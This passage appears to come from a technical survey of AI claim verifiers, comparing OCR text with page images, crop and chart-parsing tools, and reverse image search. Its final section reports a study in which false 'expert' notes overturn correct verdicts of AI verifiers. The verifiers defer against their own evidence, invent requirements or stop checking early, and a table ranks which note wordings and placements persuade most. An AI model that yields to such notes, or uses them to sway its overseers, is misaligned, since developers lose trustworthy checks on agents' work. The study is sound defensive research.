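| OCR text, extra checks | 86.2 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 62.6–71.7 |
| Better OCR, plain text | 87.7 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 69.8–73.6 |
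| Better OCR, extra checks | 88.7 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 72.6–78.6 |
| Image available, one conversation | 87.5 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 75.2–85.8 |
| AtomCite | 93.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 90.4–91.0 |

The first row uses the same system as AtomCite, but with plain OCR text in place of the page image. With Gemini, this version accepted 59.7% of the supported claims, compared with 90.4% for AtomCite. These figures imply that the text version made about 128 false fails and 16 false passes, compared with about 30 and 28 for AtomCite. Using the page image instead of text therefore prevented most of the false fails but let through about 12 more unsupported claims.

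The text version, for example, wrongly rejected a claim about the fat content of safflower. A table on the cited page supported the claim, but the OCR text had lost the table's column structure. AtomCite accepted the claim.

The first two rows use Tesseract, an older open-source engine, for most documents and Microsoft's Azure OCR for the rest. Replacing them with MinerU 2.5, a newer system, narrowed the gap. It raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points and the share of supported claims accepted by 7 to 15 points, but AtomCite stayed ahead by 2.3 to 5.9 points. Adding coordinates and table separators to the OCR text made little difference, so the way the text was laid out doesn't explain the gap.

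AtomCite also makes more model calls than the plain text version, so Qian and colleagues gave two other methods a budget at least as large. The first made four extra checks of the text, covering names, numbers, page location and tables. The second had the image and followed AtomCite's stages in a single growing conversation instead of separate calls. It scored 2.5 to 6.2 points below AtomCite, so the image alone doesn't account for AtomCite's results.

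In one case, the model in the long conversation accepted a claim that the foundation named in a page's footer was the Nutrition Foundation, although the footer named a different organisation. The model had already reasoned about neighbouring pages, and Qian and colleagues suggest that it carried the name over from them.

AtomCite's lead over Claude with better OCR and extra checks was only 2.3 points, and its lead over GPT with the single conversation was only 2.5. Neither lead is statistically significant if AtomCite's few excluded verdicts, mostly flagged conflicts, count as errors. The documents were English business and legal scans, so the results may not carry over to PDFs with good embedded text. AtomCite's accuracy was about 87% on one of the two source collections, which mixes scans with digital documents, and about 95% on the other.

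### Why stricter rules rejected correct claims

The text and image checks agreed on roughly three quarters or more of the claims. In 91 cases with Gemini, one check supported the claim and the other found no support, and in 90 of these the supporting check was the image one. Following the image check gave the right result in 87% of such cases with Gemini, 77% with Claude and 80% with GPT.

Qian and colleagues also tested using the more pessimistic of the two results. Gemini's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 86.3%, and it accepted only 65.0% of the supported claims. Requiring both checks to succeed repeats the mistakes of the weaker one, as with the agreement rule that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested.

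Splitting claims into smaller facts and requiring AtomCite to verify each one separately lowered its accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. It wrongly rejected about 10% of correct claims with one fact, 31% of those with two, and 79% of those with three or more. If each fact had an independent 10% chance of being wrongly rejected, AtomCite would reject only 27% of correct claims with three facts. The facts in longer claims may therefore be harder to check once they're separated from the rest of the sentence.

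### What happens when AtomCite repairs a citation

Before AtomCite's repairs, 34.3% of the citations in the test set were correct. Afterward, 87.0% to 89.9% of the remaining citations were correct, and the answers kept about 92% of the claims that had been cited correctly.

AtomCite is worse at finding the right page when a citation points to the wrong one. The right page was within two pages of the cited one in 69.3% of cases, and AtomCite found it in about 70% of those, so it corrected roughly half of all wrong page numbers. If the evidence is farther away, AtomCite removes the claim even though the document supports it.

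In tests with the version that splits claims, widening the search from one page on each side to five lowered the share of correct citations after repair from 91.8% to 86.9%, because the model had more plausible but wrong pages to choose from. A wrong repair can also make an invented claim look better supported, so Qian and colleagues recommend human review before removing claims in high-stakes work.

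### The audit that reversed the ranking

Constructed errors may differ from the errors that models make on their own. Qian and colleagues therefore asked six models to answer questions about documents and cite the pages they used. A program checked each citation against a list of pages known to contain the answer. If a claim contained the right answer but cited a page outside the list, the program labelled the citation an error. It found 2,468 apparent errors.

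These labels depend on the list being complete. If a contract states its value on pages 3 and 9 but the list includes only page 3, a correct citation to page 9 counts as an error. The team had searched the documents for repeated evidence but missed some.

Two people then checked the disputed labels independently. They saw only the claim and the cited page, without the labels or the verifiers' verdicts. They examined all 914 citations where at least one verifier had disagreed with the label. For the other 1,554, the team kept the original label after a check of 50 found no mistakes. The final counts were:

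- 1,909 real errors, including 240 partly supported claims
- 450 claims that the cited page did support
- 109 claims on which the two people disagreed, which the team left out

The original labels were therefore wrong for at least 18% of the apparent errors. Under those labels, the verifier with plain OCR text seemed to detect 89% to 90% of the errors, and AtomCite 79% to 82%. The text version had rejected many of the 450 supported claims, and those rejections counted as correct under the faulty labels.

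The audit reversed this ranking. AtomCite detected 97.3% to 98.6% of the real errors and wrongly rejected 5.4% to 12.3% of the supported claims. The text version detected almost every real error but wrongly rejected 43.8% to 49.3% of the supported claims. A developer who relied on the original labels would have chosen the text version, and its wrong rejections would have affected any score based on its verdicts.

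The audit is biased in AtomCite's favour, though. Of the 450 supported claims, 443 entered the audit because AtomCite had disagreed with the label when using at least one of the three models, so it was likely to do well on them. Supported claims that every verifier rejected would have stayed among the 1,554 that were only spot-checked.

Qian and colleagues calculated that a check of 50 claims that finds no mistakes is still compatible with an error rate of up to 7.3%. At that rate, AtomCite would wrongly reject 24% to 30% of the supported claims, and the text version 55% to 60%. The ranking would stay the same, but AtomCite's accuracy would be much lower than in the main figures.

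### Choosing between text, image and both

Images can also make results worse. Sun and colleagues kept the same text search and gave GPT-5 either the retrieved passages or images of the pages they came from. Average accuracy was 73.5% with text and 52.9% with images. The main exception was documents with meaningful formatting, where images raised accuracy from 40.3% to 51.6%.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the AtomCite results. AtomCite's image check processes one cited page at a time, while GPT-5 may have had to process several, some of them extremely long or wide. AtomCite also uses OCR text, and Qian and colleagues didn't test the image check alone.

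A model may also overlook text in an image it has already received. *Found but Not Read* (2026) describes a way to measure this. A small vision-language model answers a question from 16 page images, then answers it again with relevant text from those pages added. Since the text contains nothing new, any improvement must come from evidence in the images that the model didn't use the first time.

No study here compared every option on the same documents, so the following choices are partly inference:

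- For PDFs with good embedded text, use the text for exact wording and numbers, and check tables against the page image.
- For scans, search the OCR text, then check the pages it finds as both text and image.
- For contracts with edits or crossed-out terms, always include the image, even if the OCR looks accurate.
- For oversized pages, use text to locate the evidence and enlarge that part of the image.

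Cost may affect the choice, since AtomCite with Gemini cost about $0.024 per claim, compared with $0.009 for OCR text with layout information. Qian and colleagues recommend the cheaper option where missing a false citation is tolerable. But in their results, text alone missed few false citations and mostly rejected correct ones, so it seems better suited to a first check, with the image used to review every rejection. Smaller models may also save money. AtomCite reached 93.0% to 93.5% accuracy with them at about a third of the price.

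When a page's text and image disagree, the verifier's response should depend on the type of disagreement. If a scan's OCR text lacks the evidence but the image shows it, the verifier should usually follow the image. If the two give different values, such as 4.2 and −4.2, it should enlarge that part of the page and read it again. When the page has embedded text, a difference in a single digit is more likely to come from misreading the image, while a difference in table columns is more likely to come from poor text extraction.

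If the conflict remains, the verifier should abstain and show both readings to a person. The two checks directly contradicted each other in only 6 to 8 of the 928 AtomCite cases, so reviewing them needn't take much time. AtomCite keeps such claims in the answer and flags them. This is reasonable for a document a person will read, but a program that ignores the flag would treat the claims as accepted.

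Asking another model to choose the better transcription is a weak substitute for rereading the page. When Doulcet and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a page with two transcriptions that both contained errors and asked which was better, it chose the one with the more serious error in 29% of comparisons.

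## Inspecting images by cropping, chart reading and reverse image search

Enlarging part of a page or photograph helps a verifier because vision-language models rarely receive an image at full resolution. A program first shrinks the image to fit a pixel limit. The model then divides it into small squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that it processes much like a word. In Qwen2.5-VL, the starting model for ARM-Thinker, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels.

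Suppose a photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and the limit is 800,000 pixels. Each side shrinks by a factor of nearly four, so a road sign of 80 by 40 pixels becomes about 21 by 10. The sign then covers roughly a quarter of the area of one token, which also has to represent whatever surrounds the sign. A crop from the original file restores the 80 by 40 pixels, which fill about four tokens. If the tool also doubles the width and height of the crop, the sign fills about 16.

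### What a crop restores

A crop can therefore restore lost pixels, and can also spread the pixels the model already had over more tokens. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (November 2026), Ge, Li and colleagues separated these effects. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and collected 2,753 cases in which a model answered wrongly from the whole image but correctly after they added a crop of the right region. They tried replacing that crop with substitutes that needed less computation. As a control, they repeated each substitute on a random region of the same size.

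When the first image had about one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, enlarging the shrunken pixels fixed 47–73% of the cases, depending on the model and the question set. Enlarging a random region fixed 1–3%. So in many cases the detail had reached the model but occupied too few tokens. This suggests that doubling very small crops, as ARM-Thinker does, can help.

The remaining cases needed pixels that the shrunken image no longer contained. This table gives their share in per cent, averaged over the models:

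| Question set | 17 times fewer pixels | 4 times fewer pixels |
|---|---|---|
| V*, small objects | 23 | 12 |
| ZoomBench, mixed details | 41 | 23 |
| TextVQA, text in photographs | 50 | 23 |

These shares are upper limits, because enlarging the shrunken pixels more strongly also fixed some of the remaining cases. For objects, the models did best when the region was enlarged to 6 to 12 times its original width and height. For text, the benefit levelled off at about 4 times, and performance fell by 16 to 18 points when enlargement increased from 8 to 32 times.

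A verifier that reads documents should therefore crop text from the original file and enlarge it only moderately. A crop tool that works from a reduced page image, such as those ARM-Thinker's page tools return, can enlarge the small print but can't restore strokes lost when the page was reduced.

### The crop call and how it fails

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, describe a verifier for scientific claims whose crop call, like ARM-Thinker's, takes an image and two corners of a rectangle:

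`image_zoom_in(image_path, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)`

The first argument is a label such as `img1`, or the label of an earlier crop. The coordinates again run from 0 to 1,000.

But models don't all use the same scale. Ge and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL gives positions in pixels, while Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 use the scale from 0 to 1,000. Suppose an image is 2,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, and the target lies between the pixel positions (600, 300) and (800, 400). Given these numbers, a tool that expects the 0-to-1,000 scale would crop the rectangle from (1,200, 300) to (1,600, 400), which misses the target by 400 pixels. The tool gives no error message because the numbers are valid on both scales. A developer can catch this mistake by drawing a few dozen returned rectangles on the original images.

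Even with the right scale, a model often picks the wrong region. When Ge and colleagues asked the models where to look in the most reduced images, their boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19–62% of questions. Of the failures that a correct crop had fixed, 33–78% remained when the researchers used the models' boxes instead, whatever they did to the region. A coarse first image makes a detail harder to find as well as harder to read. On V*, Qwen2.5-VL located 19% of targets when the first image had one-seventeenth of the original's pixels, and 46% when it had a quarter.

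A crop can also remove context. An enlarged chart panel may show two lines clearly but omit the legend that identifies them, and a close-up of a lamp can't show whether a telephone is to its left. A wider margin reduces this risk. Ge and colleagues normally padded each region by half the length of its longer side, and crops with twice that padding still fixed 91–94% of the V* cases. Wider crops worked less well on ZoomBench, where they often included most of the image.

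Some errors arise before or after the crop itself. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a crop tool and examined 370 difficult questions that it still got wrong. The model hadn't cropped anything for 271 of them. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of 100 of these and judged that a crop was needed in 82. They also inspected all 99 wrong answers that followed a crop:

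- In 52 cases, the crop showed the wrong region.
- In 37 cases, the crop contained enough evidence, but the model still answered wrongly.
- In 10 cases, the region was right, but the target remained too small or unclear.

### Do models use the crop that comes back?

Models may not use the returned images at all, which could explain the 37 wrong answers after a good crop. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang et al., 2026) argues that the images contribute little in current systems. It suggests that the useful part is the text of the call, because writing "crop the lower-left region to inspect the handbag" makes the model state where to look and what to find.

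TextCall, developed in August 2026, tests this by withholding the crops. The model can still see the original image and writes its crop calls as usual, but a program replaces every returned image with a short note that the output was skipped. The program does this in training as well as in use, so the model never learns to expect a crop. This makes the test fairer than removing crops only at the end, which can confuse a model that has learned to rely on them.

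These are the V* results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent correct:

| Training examples | With returned crops | TextCall |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 71.73 | 76.96 |
| 65,000 | 78.53 | 78.01 |

V* has only 191 questions, so the gap is ten questions at the smaller scale and one at the larger. Across six benchmarks, the larger TextCall model averaged 71.23%, compared with 69.84% for the model with crops. TextCall was also 29% faster on V*.

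The results show that this kind of training can work without returned crops. They are weaker evidence that the benefit comes from the text of the call, because the untrained model scored 80.63% on V* when it answered directly, higher than all four trained models. Its score fell to 62.83% when tools were available, so training mainly recovered that loss. If cropping gave no overall benefit on V*, the experiment can't show whether such a benefit would come from the pixels or the text.

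Two of the paper's controls add to this doubt. In one, Shao and colleagues removed both the reasoning and the crop instructions from the training examples, and the model scored 79.06% on V*, compared with 76.96% when trained on the full text. They attribute this score to the model's existing ability to answer directly, but that ability could also explain much of TextCall's result. In the other, they trained models with crop coordinates taken from unrelated examples. Accuracy barely changed, so the text doesn't seem to help by teaching the model precise locations.

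They also compared text with images more directly by giving Gemini 3 Flash different parts of the training examples. It answered 51.2% of questions correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the image added, and 73.1% when the first reasoning step and crop code replaced the image. However, the image was the original, not a returned crop, and the reasoning step may have described what the model that wrote it saw in the image.

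Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to current benchmarks and the systems they tested. The main experiments use one model with seven billion parameters, one training dataset and one run per setting. They recommend keeping returned images when a task depends on fine visual differences that are hard to put into words.

#### Separating the tool from general improvement

In February 2026, Ma and colleagues tested models repeatedly during training, with and without the crop tool. They split the improvement into two parts:

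change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the tool's advantage

The second part made up about 30% of the total movement for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The rest, more than 70% for both models, was a general improvement that also appeared without the tool. Most of ARM-Thinker's improvement on its own benchmark also remained when its tools were off.

The percentages add up the sizes of changes throughout training, both gains and losses, so they don't measure how much of the final accuracy comes from cropping. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank as the model got better at answering without it. Before this training, Qwen3-VL could already use the crop tool and benefited from it, averaging 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without.

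Ma and colleagues also divided the tool's advantage by its effect on individual questions:

tool's advantage = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

Each term here is a share of all questions. Training mostly reduced the second term and did little to help the model correct the hardest questions with a crop. A control experiment suggests that much of the learning was general. When the same models were trained without any tool, their accuracy without tools ended at 64.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 63.6% and 68.1% after training with the tool.

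#### Evidence that the pixels can matter

In experiments by Ge and colleagues, three models answered 48–59% of V* questions correctly from the whole image at the lowest resolution tested, and 91–95% after receiving the right crop. The extra image or longer prompt can't explain the gain, because random regions fixed almost none of the failures. Even at full resolution, where a crop adds no pixels, the two Qwen models gained 11 to 15 points.

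But the researchers chose each region from known answers and supplied the crop themselves. Their results show how much a correct crop can help, but not how a trained model uses the crops it requests. Cropping also turned between 3 and 53 right answers into wrong ones in each combination of model, question set and resolution.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested trained models more directly, also in November 2026. They let each model make its first crop call on V*, then replaced the result with either a correct crop or a random one without the target. They checked whether the model's next statement matched the crop. The table gives the error rates in per cent:

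| Model | Denies a target that is visible | Reports a target that is absent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 |

DeepEyes answered that the target was present almost every time, whatever the crop showed, while CodeV usually answered that it was absent. CodeV's developers rewarded it for cropping the right region, but this evidently didn't teach it to recognise what the crop contained. CodeV would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only wrong crops.

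When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training of DeepEyes, its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its false reports of absent targets rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that the training questions became too easy. Once a model can answer from the whole image, it earns the reward for a correct answer even if it ignores the crop.

Their own model, FaithTwI, trains only on questions that meet this condition:

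accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

The threshold δ is a minimum benefit, which the team remeasures as the model improves. FaithTwI also gets a reward for answering without the tool when it can do so reliably. It reached 90.1% on V*, compared with 78.5% for its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some of that gain may be the kind of general improvement that Ma and colleagues found.

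This test measures what a model writes about a crop, which can differ from what determines its answer. In one example, the researchers replaced the returned crops with a random image and a black one. PixelReasoner and DeepEyes still wrote that the target was visible, and both correctly answered Mickey Mouse, presumably because they had recognised the character in the original image.

The four studies are compatible if returned crops can matter but many current benchmark questions don't require them. A reduced page with small print is probably closer to the coarse images in Ge and colleagues' experiments than to a V* image whose question a model can answer directly. Withholding the crop to save time would be risky there, because if the print is illegible in the first image and the verifier never receives an enlarged copy, it can't base its verdict on that print.

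### Separate tools for tables, charts and figures

A crop still leaves the verifier to read the values itself. ToolSciVer, released in July 2026, adds tools that turn tables and charts into text. Its verifier receives a claim, one or more images from a paper, and the surrounding text or captions. It can then use:

- `focus_row` and `focus_column`, which return one row or column of a table after OCR
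- `parse_content`, which uses a stronger vision-language model to convert a chart into labels and values
- `image_zoom_in`, which enlarges part of a diagram or a figure with several panels

The verifier can make up to five calls before it decides whether the claim is supported or refuted. It can't abstain. Training rewards correct verdicts reached with few calls and penalises badly formed ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested five open models on SciVer, which covers tables, charts and text from papers, and on MuSciClaims, which concentrates on figures. These are the results in per cent correct:

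| Model | SciVer: no tools | SciVer: tools, untrained | SciVer: ToolSciVer | MuSciClaims: no tools | MuSciClaims: tools, untrained | MuSciClaims: ToolSciVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 81.2 | 61.0 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.8 | 66.8 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.4 | 65.6 | 72.9 | 65.4 | 69.9 | 76.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.4 | 60.0 | 76.4 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 74.9 |
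| Gemma4-E4B | 73.9 | 65.9 | 76.5 | 73.7 | 68.9 | 74.3 |

ToolSciVer scored higher than the untrained models without tools in every case, by 2.6 to 11.1 points on SciVer and 0.6 to 17.6 on MuSciClaims. Giving tools to untrained models lowered four of the five SciVer scores, as it had with ARM-Thinker's starting model.

The experiment didn't include a model trained on the same claims without tools, so the table can't separate the effect of the tools from that of training. The instructions for the models without tools may also have lowered their scores by causing false fails, because they told the model to be sceptical and to treat any ambiguity as a reason to reject the claim.

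Another test suggests that training accounts for much of the gain. Zhou and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions of the decisive evidence and removed all the tools. On 300 claims, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B was right 60.3% of the time and the trained version 71.7%, so training had improved the model's judgment of evidence even without tools.

The specialised tools also had mixed results against general image-editing tools. Zhou and colleagues trained two earlier systems, VTool-R1 and OpenThinkIMG, on the same claims. On SciVer, ToolSciVer beat the better of the two by 9.7 points using InternVL3.5-8B, tied it using Qwen3.5-4B, and trailed it by 4.4 points using Qwen3.5-9B.

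The trained verifier usually matched the tool to the image. It sent 89% of its calls on tables to the table tools and 74% of its calls on charts to the chart parser. Figures with several panels were harder, and only about half of its calls on them ran successfully.

#### How a chart error becomes a wrong verdict

Suppose a chart shows that method A reached 72% and method B reached 68%. The parser reads the values correctly but swaps the legend labels, and returns "A: 68, B: 72" with no sign of an error. A verifier checking the claim that A performed better than B reasons correctly from this text and rejects the claim, even though it is true.

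Zhou and colleagues list such reading errors as a limitation of ToolSciVer, especially with dense tables, small labels, plots with several data series and uncommon chart formats. They didn't measure how often these errors occur. Training the verifier to choose tools better can't correct a value that the parser has misread.

A developer can reduce the risk by making the verifier compare the parsed values with an enlarged crop that includes the legend and axes. This comparison is most useful when the verdict depends on a small difference or on which line belongs to which label. A second call to the same parser is a weaker check because it may repeat the mistake.

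### Reverse image search and the origin of a photograph

Cropping and chart parsing cannot settle a claim such as "this photograph shows last week's flood in Jakarta" if the picture contains no date or place name, because an authentic photograph may come from another city or year. Reverse image search takes an image as its query and returns web pages that contain the same image or a similar one. The text and dates of those pages can reveal an earlier use.

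A reverse image search can refute a claim about when a photograph was taken, but failing to find an earlier copy shouldn't count as support for the claim. If a page from 2019 shows the same photograph, it can't depict last week's flood. If the search finds no earlier copy, the photograph may be new, or the search engine may have missed the older page.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to verify claims that combine text and images. The dataset contains 1,297 such claims from fact-checking articles, 352 of them in the test set. Human annotators used reverse image search for 67.3% of the test claims.

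Teams could search the web themselves or use a collection the organisers prepared for each claim. The organisers searched for relevant text and images, added results from reverse image search, and excluded fact-checking sites that would reveal the answer. They also ran misleading queries with altered names, dates and events to add plausible but irrelevant pages.

Each system had to return its evidence as well as a verdict. A language model compared this evidence with the annotators' evidence and calculated the share that the system had found. The main score was

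score = claims with a correct verdict and an evidence score of at least 0.3 / all claims

A system that always answered "refuted" would give the correct verdict on 78.1% of the test claims, but it would score zero without evidence. These are the results for the top three teams and the organisers' baseline:

| System | Evidence score | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.54 | 0.5455 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.46 | 0.5369 |
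| AIC CTU | 0.33 | 0.3466 |
| Baseline | 0.17 | 0.1136 |

The winner finished only three claims ahead of the second-place team. All six teams beat the baseline, but even the winner met both conditions on little more than half of the claims.

#### How one system searched

The third-placed system shows how the search works in practice. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, describe these steps:

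1. A program sends each image in the claim to Google Lens, which returns up to 30 pages with a small copy of the matching image.
2. Another program extracts the text of each page.
3. The system removes pages that appeared after the claim, as well as pages it can't read, and keeps the first nine that remain.
4. A separate text search adds seven passages from the prepared collection.
5. GPT-5.1 receives the claim, its images and the retrieved text, then writes the evidence and the verdict in a single call.

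The language model costs about $0.013 per claim, each image search costs $0.003, and paid page extraction can add up to about $0.05 per image. The model receives only a note that each page contained a similar picture, not the picture itself. This keeps the prompt simple, but the verifier can't check whether the page shows the same photograph or one of a different flood in a similar street. A safer design would compare the two images before using the page's date.

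Ullrich and Drchal didn't test their system without reverse image search, so the contribution of that tool is unknown.

#### The main errors

Many failures began with missing pages. Google Lens often returned nothing for older claims or graphic images, and Facebook and Instagram blocked extraction of many results. The prepared collection also contained empty pages and pages with only menus or cookie notices. HUMANE used a better extraction program and obtained 24.4% more text about the claims and 15.7% more about their images. Cao and colleagues recommend using several image search engines, since one may find pages that another misses.

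Systems also did badly when the correct verdict was "not enough evidence". HUMANE scored zero on these claims and ADA-AGGR 0.05, while the weak baseline scored 0.19. Only about 21 test claims had this label, so the exact ranking means little, but all the systems scored low, which resembles the failure to abstain found in text searches.

The evidence score is unreliable. When people rated how fully the systems' evidence covered the reference evidence, the correlation between two raters was 0.50, while the correlation between human and automatic ratings was 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement). For HUMANE, the correlation between human and automatic ratings was only 0.06. Its evidence contained only text, while some of the reference evidence included images that the human raters often considered unnecessary. The human ratings still mostly agreed with the final ranking of the teams.

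The wording of the evidence also affected the score. On the development claims, Ullrich and Drchal's system scored 0.31 when it submitted only its answers to its own questions, and 0.39 when it submitted the questions too.

### A crop-swap test for a verifier

A developer can find out whether a verifier uses its crops by changing them and counting the verdicts that change. The procedure below extends the test by Zhao and colleagues from statements about a crop to the final verdict:

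1. Collect about 200 claims that depend on a small detail in a known position. Keep only claims on which the verifier does little better than guessing from the whole image but does well with the correct crop.
2. Run the verifier until its first crop call, and save everything up to that point.
3. Continue from there with the correct crop and record the verdict. Do this twice, to measure how often the verdict changes by itself.
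4. Continue from the same point with a blank image, with a random region of the same size, and with a contradictory crop in which the decisive detail is different.
5. Turn off further crops in the main test, so that the verifier can't replace the altered image with a good one. In a second run, allow them and count how often it tries again.

You can make the contradictory crop by editing the detail in the original file, for example changing 4.2 to 7.2, and checking that the reduced image still looks the same. If the detail is legible in the whole image, the verifier may detect the conflict and correctly discount the crop.

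The expected results depend on whether the verifier uses the crop:

| Returned image | Verifier that uses the crop | Verifier that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct crop | Correct verdict | Often no better than guessing |
| Blank image | Abstention | Same verdict as before |
| Random region | Abstention | Same verdict as before |
| Contradictory crop | Opposite verdict | Same verdict as before |

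A verifier that can't abstain, such as ToolSciVer, should fall to about the level of guessing with the blank and random images.

For each replacement, subtract the changes that happen anyway:

effect of the crop = share changed after the swap − share changed on repetition

Suppose 8 of 200 verdicts (4%) change when the verifier receives the correct crop twice, and 68 (34%) change when it receives the contradictory crop. The effect is 30 percentage points. That would be a poor result on claims chosen because the detail is illegible without a crop, since the verifier kept its verdict in about two thirds of the cases where the evidence had reversed.

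Accuracy on the correct crops belongs in the results alongside the number of changed verdicts. A verifier like CodeV, which denies almost everything it is shown, could abstain correctly on every blank and random image but would fail on the correct crops. It also helps to record whether the verifier states that the target is visible, because it could falsely report a target in a blank image and still abstain.

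The same method can measure the chart errors that ToolSciVer's tests did not measure. The developer swaps two labels or changes one value in the parser's output, leaves the chart itself unchanged, and counts how many correct verdicts become wrong. For reverse image search, the developer can replace the search result with a page about a similar but different photograph. A verifier that compares the pictures should reject that page, but one that reads only the text will probably accept its date.

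## Weighing evidence against prior opinions and conflicting sources

A verifier can find the right evidence and read it correctly but still reach the wrong verdict if it gives some information too much or too little weight. Its prompt may contain an earlier opinion, such as a reviewer's comment or a risk score from a cheaper model, and its sources may contradict each other.

### A false note from an expert

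*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an earlier opinion can sway a verifier against evidence it collected itself. Four verifiers judged whether an AI agent had completed its task. They received the full record of the agent's work and, depending on the task, tools to run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. Each of the five datasets included automatic checks that supplied the correct verdicts.

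Each verifier first judged each task three times, and the majority counted as its normal verdict. It then judged the task three more times with a one-sentence note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it met, or didn't meet, the requirements. The note always contradicted the verifier's normal verdict and contained no facts about the work.

This table gives the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned, in per cent:

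| Verifier | Databases | Files | Web research | Terminal tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 39 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 10 | 27 | 18 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77 | 57 | 14 | 33 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 | 29 | 6 | 14 | 36 |

Brown and colleagues summarise this as up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches the average for Opus 4.7 across the datasets. Individual results range from 3% to 77%. The 77% figure is one of the least precise because it is based on 47 verdicts (36 of 47), while each figure for software repairs is based on more than 350.

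Without notes, the four verifiers were about equally accurate, from 70.5% for GPT-OSS-120B to 76.3% for Opus 4.7. If a false note accompanied every correct verdict, Opus 4.7 would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four, and Sonnet 4.6 only to 66.8%. A developer who chose the verifier with the highest accuracy without notes would have picked the one that deferred most to the notes. Sonnet 4.6 may look more resistant than it is, because it had also produced the work in the terminal and software tasks and may have favoured its own output.

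Some of the changes in verdict are probably due to chance. Taking the majority of three runs reduces this noise, but Brown and colleagues don't report how often two sets of runs without a note would disagree. This omission matters most for their weaker note, whose writer admits to having only skimmed the work. That note overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note, and part of the 11% could be due to chance.

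### What makes a note persuasive

In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.6 examined failed attempts and marked which errors on a fixed list had occurred. A note then claimed that the attempt contained the errors on the list. The effect of the note is

effect = (errors marked with the note − errors marked without it) / (errors on the list − errors marked without it)

If the verifier marks two of seven errors without the note and five with it, the effect is 3/5, or 60%. Brown and colleagues changed one property of the note at a time:

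| Property | Version | Effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | States that the errors are present | 65 |
| Wording | Reports that someone flagged them and asks for a check | 22 |
| Source | Domain expert | 80 |
| Source | Nobody named | 62 |
| Source | Earlier language model verifier | 38 |
| Certainty | "definitely" | 62 |
| Certainty | "possibly" | 22 |
| Placement | The verifier's standing instructions | 77 |
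| Placement | A user message after the agent's record | 66 |
| Placement | A single message in the agent's own voice | 43 |

The wording result is the most useful in practice, because a developer passing on a reviewer's concern can phrase it as something to check. Scattering the note through the agent's record 25 times had about the same effect as inserting it once.

There was no answer key for the individual errors, so some of the extra marks may have been right. The percentages show how much the note influenced the verifier, not how many mistakes it caused.

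Notes claiming failure misled the verifier more than notes claiming success on four of the five datasets. On the database tasks, a note claiming failure turned 61% of correct passes into false fails, while a note claiming success turned 34% of correct fails into false passes. Software repairs were the exception, with corresponding rates of 21% and 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that passing tests in the agent's record made the verifier less likely to change a pass to a fail.

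### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

One database task was to add 200 customer records to a table. Without a note, the verifier counted the new rows, checked the customer numbers and compared individual records with the task data. It passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. When told in a note that an expert had found the work unsuccessful, it ran the same kinds of checks, found all 200 rows again, and wrote that the database strongly indicated success. It then deferred to the expert and failed the work with a confidence of 0.7, listing the expert's opinion among its evidence.

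Brown and colleagues call this over-trust: the verifier reaches the correct conclusion and then gives it up. A verifier could also fail the same 200 rows by making up a requirement that the task never contained, or by stopping before it counted them. Both of these failures occurred on other tasks:

- **Inventing support:** an agent had to sort nine files by size, and the verifier confirmed that all nine were in the right folders. It then argued that the agent had sorted only a backup copy, although its own check showed that this was the folder under evaluation.
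- **Stopping early:** an agent had to analyse a database of 300,024 employees but made its own sample tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the verifier made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After a note that the work was complete, it made 11 calls, never queried the real tables and gave 95.

Three language models compared the runs with and without the note and sorted the harmful changes into these types. Deferring accounted for 67% of the harmful changes for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus, while the two open models had a more even mix. Three people then labelled 97 of the changes without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they classed 73% as deferring, 18% as stopping early and 9% as inventing support. The labelling models had found invented support in 26 of the 97 cases and the people in only 9, so the automatic labels probably undercount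 deferring.

More searching can help a verifier that stops early, but a verifier that defers already has the evidence it needs. Consistent with this, the two Claude verifiers changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated longer. The correlation between the number of turns and a harmful change was 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.21 for Opus 4.7, but −0.12 for Qwen3-235B and −0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B.

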